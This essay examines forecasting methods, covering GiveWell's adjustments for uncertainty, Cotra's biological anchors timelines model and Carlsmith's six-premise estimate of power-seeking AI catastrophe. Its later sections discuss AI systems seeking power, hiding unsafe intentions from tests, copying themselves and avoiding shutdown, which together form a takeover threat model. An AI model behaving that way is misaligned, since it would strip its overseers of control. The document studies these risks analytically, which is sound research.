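Suppose charities' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives one charity a score of 10. If the calculation's standard error is 0.5, a donor should estimate the true score at 8. If the standard error is 1, she should estimate it at 5, which is the halfway correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse. If the standard error is 10, she should estimate it at 0.1.

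For a rough guess that could easily be worthless or half the true value, Karnofsky set the error equal to the estimate itself. The formula then becomes $x/(x^2+1)$:

| Claimed value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Once the claimed benefit exceeds 1 unit, larger claims are less persuasive. Karnofsky used this result to answer a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Someone who assumes the stranger is 99.99 percent likely to be lying could still find that paying has a high expected value. If the claimed benefit is a million units, that assumption gives an expected value of 100 units, while Karnofsky's formula gives a millionth of one unit.

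In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky used the same mathematics to show the value of further checks. He supposed that a donor makes several equally rough estimates that agree and have independent errors. The adjusted value can be at most 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 1.5 with nine. Two calculations about the same charity usually share data and assumptions, so they count for less than two independent ones. GiveWell therefore preferred to test a charity's story in different ways, much as an investigative journalist would.

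How much a claim shrinks depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure. The philosopher Toby Ord, also of Giving What We Can, doubted that errors grow in proportion to the estimate. If they grew with its square root, the adjusted value would keep rising with the claim, though never above 1. Karnofsky replied that errors must grow in proportion if every rough guess is equally likely to be worthless. That assumption may be fair for back-of-the-envelope guesses, but not for carefully researched estimates.

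Carl Shulman, another reader, objected to the bell curve. Under it, the odds of a charity being seven standard deviations above average are one in hundreds of billions, so a donor who believed in it could never accept, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did vastly more good than ordinary charity. Shulman also argued that the bell curve would absurdly let a donor conclude, without investigating, that humanity is doomed. If humanity will survive and spread through space, preventing its early extinction must be enormously valuable, and the bell curve rules out projects that valuable.

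Karnofsky agreed that nobody should apply a bell curve to the number of lives saved, and suggested applying it to the logarithm instead. Ord thought that even this gave the best charities too low a probability. The basic lesson still holds, since a nearly worthless estimate should hardly change anyone's mind whatever the shape of the prior. But a prior that allows for a few extraordinary charities gives a donor much more reason to look for them.

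### Hidden weights and strange conclusions

Ord's main objection was that Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value with a bad way of calculating it. A complete model would already include the prior, the likely errors and expert opinion, so it would produce the right expected value without a separate cap.

Karnofsky accepted the goal and considered both of his styles imperfect approximations of an ideal. He disagreed on practical grounds, and Amodei defended this position by comparing explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Amodei also thought that people are tempted to forget the caveats on written probabilities because the numbers seem so decisive.

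A more complete method would combine several models, but this is hard to do well. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) proposed giving each model a weight that falls as its uncertainty rises, as in the 2011 formula. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, tested this on two models, one valuing an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and the other at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that when two models with such narrow ranges differ this much, one of them is probably badly wrong. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected value is 5,500. Karnofsky defended the lower figure, but the sensible response is to find out why the models differ.

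None of this shows that people do better when they weigh everything in their heads. Karnofsky feared that writing down only the considerations he could name and justify would make his conclusions less accurate. Research on formulas and experts suggests the opposite for repeated decisions. When a reader mentioned Dawes's equal weights in 2013, Karnofsky replied that such simple formulas are very different from expected-value calculations, which are often complicated and full of guesses. He was right, but Dawes's method closely resembles cluster thinking. If a funder scores each charity from 1 to 5 on several criteria and adds up the scores, no criterion can add more than 5 points. GiveWell used something close to such a scale in 2014. A funder who wants to cap each criterion's influence can therefore do so with a written rule, applied to every charity in the same way.

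Without a written rule, outsiders can't tell whether a cluster thinker has weighed the arguments or defended a favourite conclusion. Helen Toner raised this worry in the comments on the 2014 essay, because both kinds of people answer a refutation with a new argument. Beckstead was as worried about his own reasoning, because if he had ten arguments for a view and a critic refuted one, he could tell himself that nine remained. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one kind of reasoning for the other. Writing down the arguments and their weights before the discussion would help, because a refuted argument would then have to lower the total.

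*The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) raises a related problem. A funder who compares charities by how promising they feel is still choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates, so the optimizer's curse can affect her even if she does no arithmetic.

A cap can also block a conclusion that is strange but correct. Robert Wiblin, another of the readers, imagined a charity that promotes space settlement and already scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but ranks below another charity overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score stays at 5, so it still ranks below the other. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes than sequence thinkers, but make them when the most is at stake. Karnofsky answered that the decision might be reasonable, since the case for the charity could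 be just as shaky after the discovery. He added that a moderately robust argument can still carry a lot of weight if it concerns something very important, such as a possible nuclear meltdown.

Shulman offered a way to reduce the conflict without a cap. Estimates often differ by many orders of magnitude because they include effects on future generations for one cause but not the other. Counting the vaccination charity's distant effects too would shrink the gap. Karnofsky doubted that it would shrink enough, because those effects are so hard to guess. But Shulman's check takes little effort, and a funder should try it before rejecting an extreme result.

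### How GiveWell treats uncertainty now

GiveWell's critics have since asked for more modelling of uncertainty. Noah Haber, a winner of its criticism contest, argued that GiveWell was exposed to the optimizer's curse. Haber wanted it to run Monte Carlo simulations and judge each programme by a low result, such as the 20th percentile.

In its December 2023 reply, GiveWell said it already tries to correct doubtful figures before they enter a model. One study found that deworming children raises their income as adults by 10 percent. No other study has confirmed this, and the effect seems too large given how little the treatment changed things like years of schooling. GiveWell therefore counts only 13 percent of it, an income gain of 1.3 percent. The 2011 formula, with a prior centred on zero, would give the same correction if the study's likely error were 2.6 times as large as the spread of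 plausible effects, but GiveWell makes the adjustment by judgment instead. It takes the evidence for preventive malaria medicine almost at face value, because several good trials agree.

GiveWell already corrects its estimates for uncertainty, so it thinks that also ranking programmes by a low result would penalise the uncertain ones twice. It could remove those corrections and shrink the final estimate instead, but its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a programme is 18 times as good as cash. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* does shrink the final estimate. Its rough calculation suggests that a funder with low initial expectations of GiveWell's top charities might give less to New Incentives, which encourages childhood vaccination with cash payments.

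GiveWell also found places where it had trusted noisy data. Based on tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had reduced its estimate of how well nets work by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. In many countries, the share of mosquitoes that died in these tests ranged from 0 to 100 percent. GiveWell concluded that the difference between Chad and Nigeria was probably mostly noise and might have steered money away from Chad. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2 percent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36 percent in a Nigerian state. Yet in an Indian trial, the rotavirus vaccine had cut severe stomach illness by 54 percent.

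GiveWell said it would now routinely publish ranges for important inputs, each of which it thinks has a 50% chance of containing the true value. It also planned simple Monte Carlo simulations for some programmes, including its top charities. The range for the Ugandan nets runs from 7 to 27 times as good as cash. GiveWell would still rank programmes by its best guess, so it did not expect the ranges to change its funding much. Staff can use the ranges to see which inputs deserve more research and to keep in mind how uncertain the final figure is.

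A simulation covers only what is in the model, so GiveWell still relies on cluster thinking. Its cost-effectiveness estimate remains the most important consideration, but staff also ask what experts think, whether the case for a grant is convincing without the numbers, and whether the charity has a good record. They don't always convert the answers into the model's units, and in 2023 GiveWell had not worked out how to weigh them consistently. When staff doubt a result, such as one programme coming out twice as good as another, they look for the inputs responsible and question both the model and their intuition. This can catch errors, but if they keep adjusting until the two agree, the model may just reflect what they already believed.

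GiveWell acknowledges it can't show that its method is better than Haber's, because it rarely learns the true value of an input. Follow-up studies of past grants may reveal some of its errors, but for most inputs it does not expect to find out whether its adjustments made its estimates more accurate.

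## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

AI forecasters can check some of their inputs more easily than GiveWell can. For example, they can measure the price of computing years before the event they are trying to date. The most closely examined model that uses such inputs is the one Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that Karnofsky was helping to lead at the time. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released the model, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that its numbers were very much in flux.

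### From brains to dates

Developers train an AI by having computers adjust it over and over until its answers improve. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative AI would take. Cotra reasoned that whatever amount had produced the human brain should be enough, but there are very different ways to count that amount. Epoch AI, a research group, summarised her six answers, which she called anchors, in 2022:

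| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
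| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was too low. She considered her largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon, the amount of experience an AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Suppose a brain-sized network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹³ examples, each lasting one horizon. Training it takes 10²⁹ operations if the horizon is a second, 10³⁴ if it is about a day, and 3 × 10³⁶ if it is a year.

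She then projected how much computation a developer could buy. She expected its price to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest national economy. A rough version of her calculation for 2050 starts from the 10¹⁷ operations she thought a dollar bought in 2020. If the price halves 12 times, the efficiency of algorithms doubles 10 times and the spending limit is $500 billion, a developer can afford the equivalent of

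$$10^{17} \times 2^{12} \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 2^{10} \approx 2 \times 10^{35}$$

operations with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the median for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 60 percent of the weight. Each anchor really covers a wide range, and with those ranges included, Cotra's model gave a 47 percent chance that the training would be affordable by 2050. It gave 8 percent by 2030 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her most conservative inputs moved the median to 2090 and her most aggressive ones moved it to 2040.

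In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forecast forward to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to do most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly develop the rest, and that developers might train it on short tasks. She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

### A limit on one side

Karnofsky did not think the model named a year. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), agreed with critics that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by such brute force, and that the model left out obvious obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable training data. He thought it could still show which forecasts were reasonable. By 2060 developers would be able to afford almost any training run that Cotra thought necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems.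 He therefore gave these probabilities, along with the range he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | 67% | 33–90% |

His argument works best as a limit on how late transformative AI could arrive. If brute force would work, a cheaper method would only bring it sooner. It could arrive sooner by any margin, though, so the cost of brute force doesn't limit how early it could come. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50 percent for 2036 rested partly on separate judgments. He saw no particular reason to expect a completely new approach within 15 years, and thought that might be too little time to assemble the right training data.

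That ceiling now looks like the weakest part of Karnofsky's table. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, which is close to what Cotra had come to count as transformative. The same forecast made in 2021 would have fallen outside Karnofsky's range.

Some readers reduced the model to a single date anyway. In a later online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one participant accepted "~30 year median timelines" as a summary of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020, but complained that it left out a lot of detail.

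### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought the model could not even set a limit. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010, and human-level AI to follow at around the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec was wrong because he had a trend only for the available computation, while the date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge.

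Yudkowsky argued that biological comparisons cannot show when human-level AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year that engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it. Combining several such comparisons does not help if none of them bears on the date. He also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away, because the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts of human-level AI always are.

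In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky pointed out that Cotra had discussed other routes to transformative AI, and that his upper limit required only that something close to existing methods would work with enough computation. Computation also differs from watts in a relevant way, because by 2020 researchers had found that neural networks improved regularly when trained with more computation, and there was no such evidence about electricity. Karnofsky thought Moravec's prediction of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressively good for 1988, when most people would have dismissed the idea.

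Yudkowsky doubted that existing methods would work, however far they were scaled up. He suspected that a vastly larger GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. AI has since improved far beyond that, mostly along the path Cotra expected, although developers have also added new techniques, such as having models reason at length before they answer.

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which Open Philanthropy's side asks how an estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair. He distinguishes his claim that the method reveals little about the date from his own view, held for other reasons, that Cotra's date was too late.

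One of those reasons has held up well. Researchers are always looking for methods that need less computation, so an estimate based on current methods will usually be too high. Cotra had allowed for this with her figure for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought the figure was far too low. By his estimate, it implied that AI had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computation, which he found absurd.

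### The neglected input

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's data from 2020 to 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she expected. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap, measured in powers of ten.

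The growth rate matters so much because the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors is large, about 12 powers of ten. Covering it takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold mistake about how much computation a brain-sized network needs would move the slower date by less than two years. Removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, though critics had concentrated on the strange anchors.

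Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms mainly from one paper. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because she thought researchers might improve faster on narrow tasks with clear scores than on a transformative AI. Her adjustment caused a little under a third of the error, and relying on AlexNet caused the rest. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

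Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her figure, as several did. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and gave the algorithms figure as an example. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn put his own assumptions into a modified version and got a median of 2036. He also thought Cotra's results were overconfident because she had used single values instead of ranges for the trends in price and algorithms. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

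Another reader entered their own values in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people will choose the numbers that fit their intuitions. The reader said that experimenting with the model had instead changed their intuitions. The critic's worry is most serious for the weights on the anchors, which nobody can measure, and less serious for algorithmic efficiency, since researchers can now check that against data.

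### Updating the later models

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research, which brought its median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reports that Davidson expected it to take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Epoch AI's later model, GATE, also includes this feedback. Davidson's model and GATE both use Cotra's method to estimate the computation needed for training, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, so neither is independent evidence that the method works.

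In 2025, John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model, and the date by which AI could do essentially all economic tasks moved from about 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* presents the move to 2030 as the result of correcting them and concludes that Cotra's approach was sound apart from one or two inputs. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That estimate cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to base on data, so much of the updated date also depended on judgment.

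Crox's conservative scenario put full automation in 2035. The aggressive scenario put it in 2026, which now looks too early. The central estimate agrees with many current forecasts, but this doesn't show that it is right, because those forecasts could also be wrong.

### Researchers and superforecasters

Nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's date was, because AI has not had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. By her definition, AI would have to raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. That could take years longer than building AI able to do the work. If growth reaches that level around 2030, her original median was about 22 years too late.

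AI researchers who gave dates without a shared model would have been further off. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys that asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year drop between the last two surveys was about as large as Cotra's revision, but the researchers had not written down the assumptions behind their dates, so nobody can tell which assumptions changed.

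Answers to the 2023 survey also depended heavily on the wording. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. Machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation too, so most of this 69-year gap probably comes from how people respond to the question. A quantitative model could also get both dates wrong, but its builder would have to specify why they were 69 years apart.

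Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad and other tests. Across four such questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and subject experts about 25 percent. Cotra's model cannot be compared with these forecasts, because it uses computation to estimate the date of one distant event and predicts no test scores before then. Yudkowsky had also criticized this, because he thought that anyone able to date transformative AI should be able to make bold predictions about the years before it.

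Some forecasters who used much simpler methods may turn out to be more accurate than Cotra. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s by comparing the brain's speed with the growth of computing power. But Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed his date to 2040. With forecasts spread over 30 years, one or two were likely to be close by luck. Yudkowsky is hard to score because he avoided giving a median year, although *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

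Cotra's model was therefore probably slightly less wrong than the researchers' surveys. Its weakest input was also easy to find, since she had pointed it out herself. Correcting it took longer because readers in 2020 who distrusted her figure for algorithms had little data for choosing a better one. Crox's comparison with measured growth rates came five years later.

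## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Cotra's readers could eventually compare her inputs with measured trends, but her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, had almost nothing to measure when he estimated how likely AI is to take control of the world from humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the question into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith cared less about the final number than about giving people something specific to disagree with. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to fill in the same six steps. Their answers test whether written numbers expose hidden assumptions, and whether people agree more once they have seen those assumptions.

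### Six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He argued that such a system may seek power whatever its goals are, because power helps with almost any goal. Each probability below covers the period to 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true:

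| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
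| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith left a 20 percent chance that the incentives premise was false, because collections of narrow tools that make no plans of their own might do most of the work people want from AI. He gave the third premise only 40 percent, although he expected full control of an AI's goals to be very difficult. Developers might remove most power-seeking by penalising it in training, and tests should catch many unsafe systems unless the systems hide their intentions. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thought people would still have a fair chance of regaining control after that much damage.

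Carlsmith called his overall estimate highly unstable. It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he put the lower end at 0.1 percent when answering readers' comments. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

In March 2022 Carlsmith told an audience at Harvard that his total had risen above 10 percent, mostly because he had become more worried about the four premises from incentives to loss of power. Small increases in those four are enough to double the total, for example from 80 to 95 percent, 40 to 48, 65 to 77 and 40 to 48. But he said he had not pinned down his new estimates, so readers can't examine the new total premise by premise, as they could the 5 percent he abandoned.

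### The same steps, different people

Carlsmith, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published the answers of ten named reviewers and two anonymous ones. They included Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was very pessimistic about AI, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, David Wallace and David Thorstad, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, also took part. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added the median answers of 21 superforecasters. Here are some of the results, in percent, with the product of the six steps beside the total that each reviewer gave:

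| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to align | Damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
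| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Most of that range comes from Thorstad's estimate, which differs from Carlsmith's mainly because of two answers. Thorstad gave only a 1 in 1,000 chance that alignment would be much harder, and a 1 in 200 chance that humanity would permanently lose power after the damage.

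The differences among the other reviewers are spread across several premises. Soares gave a higher probability than Garfinkel at all six steps, and although none was more than six times Garfinkel's, the product is 170 times as high. Settling their disagreement would mean settling six smaller ones, or finding a belief that affects them all, such as a belief about how competently governments and companies respond to danger.

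The steps were most useful for comparing Wallace with the anonymous engineer. Both put the risk at 2 percent, so a survey of totals alone would have recorded them as agreeing. But Wallace's total was low mainly because he doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070. He thought enormous damage very likely only if the first three premises were all true. The engineer was almost sure that developers could build them but expected people to notice and correct problems before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

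A reader who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, and who thinks the incentives to build AI agents are obvious now that companies compete to do so, could set the first two premises to 100 percent. That raises Carlsmith's total to 10 percent, the engineer's to 5 and Wallace's to 21. This is only a rough update, because the later answers also depend on the date. Carlsmith had counted on having up to 50 years to work on alignment.

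The answers in the table are less comparable than they look. Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system with his own, so some of his numbers are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's figures may also have influenced the reviewers, four of whom gave exactly his 80 percent for incentives. The AI researcher Rohin Shah avoided this by filling in the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. Shah reported a total of 3 percent in the Alignment Newsletter and later thought it should be about 4 percent.

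### Do six steps give too low an answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspected that the format had produced Carlsmith's low total. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step roughly even odds. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6 percent, and three multiply to 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these totals, which don't depend on the actual risk from AI. Yudkowsky had counted this reluctance to give high probabilities as part of the multiple-stage fallacy.

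Forecasters can also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. By the fifth premise, developers have built dangerous systems, failed to align them and let them do a trillion dollars of damage. A world in which all that has gone wrong probably has very fast AI progress or very poor government, and either would make it harder to regain control. Suppose that Carlsmith had not fully allowed for this, and should have given 80 percent to the damage and 70 percent to the loss of power, instead of 65 and 40:

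$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \approx 0.11$$

Changing two inputs more than doubles the total. Carlsmith partly accepted this criticism and told Soares he was thinking of raising the fifth probability, because worlds with that much damage and worlds in which humanity loses control might overlap more than he had assumed.

Carlsmith's six steps also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his six probabilities a lower bound, and would have added one or two percentage points for such cases. In his replies to readers, he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total estimate would rise from 5 percent to 10 percent.

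Carlsmith still saw value in splitting questions into steps, because some predictions require several unlikely things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A forecaster who judged that in one step might overlook how much it requires. If a common cause links the steps, he recommended making it a premise. In Nate Silver's forecast of the Republican nomination, for example, one premise could have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

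Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in six steps. Restating the argument as a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe did not test the estimate, as Soares pointed out, because the calculation is the same.

Soares suggested treating survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several conditions. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which look moderate but were not his real estimates, give only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. But his example has the same fault he found in Carlsmith's estimate, because it leaves out routes to the outcome. Ten years might be enough, for instance,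 if alignment turned out to be very easy. Carlsmith's last three premises are much closer to true requirements for catastrophe, since AI can hardly disempower everyone without doing a trillion dollars of damage.

Listing many routes to disaster can also push an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. Ten independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster give a 65 percent chance that at least one does. If the true chance for each is 3 percent, the combined chance is only 26 percent.

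The reviews give some idea of how large the bias is. In three of them, the longer calculation gave the lower number. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied a risk of 0.4 percent, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. Soares got 77 percent from three steps and 69 percent from six. Kokotajlo's steps came to 44 percent, but he put the risk at 65 percent, partly to correct for the fallacy.

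A larger survey by Bates found a similar gap, but it may come from how he combined the answers. He asked 42 people for the chance that AI, once invented, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, while their average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least partly expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Multiplying averages can create such a gap by itself, which is how the grant-maker got 34 percent when her beliefs implied 42. The superforecasters' 0.2 percent is unreliable for a similar reason, because it is the product of six separate medians.

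A direct estimate may also be wrong. Van Gelder (2016) mentions in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that people are also said to make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the chances of independent events. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all succeed is only 35 percent, and a person who judges them together may well guess higher.

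The number of steps has too small an effect to explain why Soares and Carlsmith disagree, since Soares used Carlsmith's six steps and still got 69 percent. Soares could reply that he had corrected his probabilities for the fallacy and Carlsmith had not. But they also gave different reasons at particular steps, and they would still disagree for those reasons if neither had multiplied the probabilities.

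### Finding a disagreement without settling it

One such difference concerned AI systems that could cause a trillion dollars of damage but could not take all power from humans. Soares thought there would be few of these, so people would probably get no large warning. He also thought governments would waste a warning if they got one, as he believed they had wasted COVID-19. Carlsmith found that comparison fairly compelling, but replied that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon, governments would react drastically, perhaps with bans on research. Soares agreed that this disaster might change minds, but thought it too unlikely to matter. Neither persuaded the other, but they were now arguing about something much more specific than whether the risk was 5 percent or 77 percent.

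The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42 percent versus 21) and the last three a much lower one (0.5 percent versus 25). They thought developers would probably build dangerous AI, but that people would almost certainly stop it before it took over. They were also much less sure than he was that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. That depends partly on moral views about what AI systems would do with the future, so no forecasting record can settle it.

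Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The third reason justifies a small change only if he had expected them to disagree by this much. He had warned in his report that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it, so he had reason to give outsiders' views extra weight.

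Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a similar stalemate in the 2022 tournament, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts still disagreed widely about extinction after four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent.

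The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But even a question like this was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

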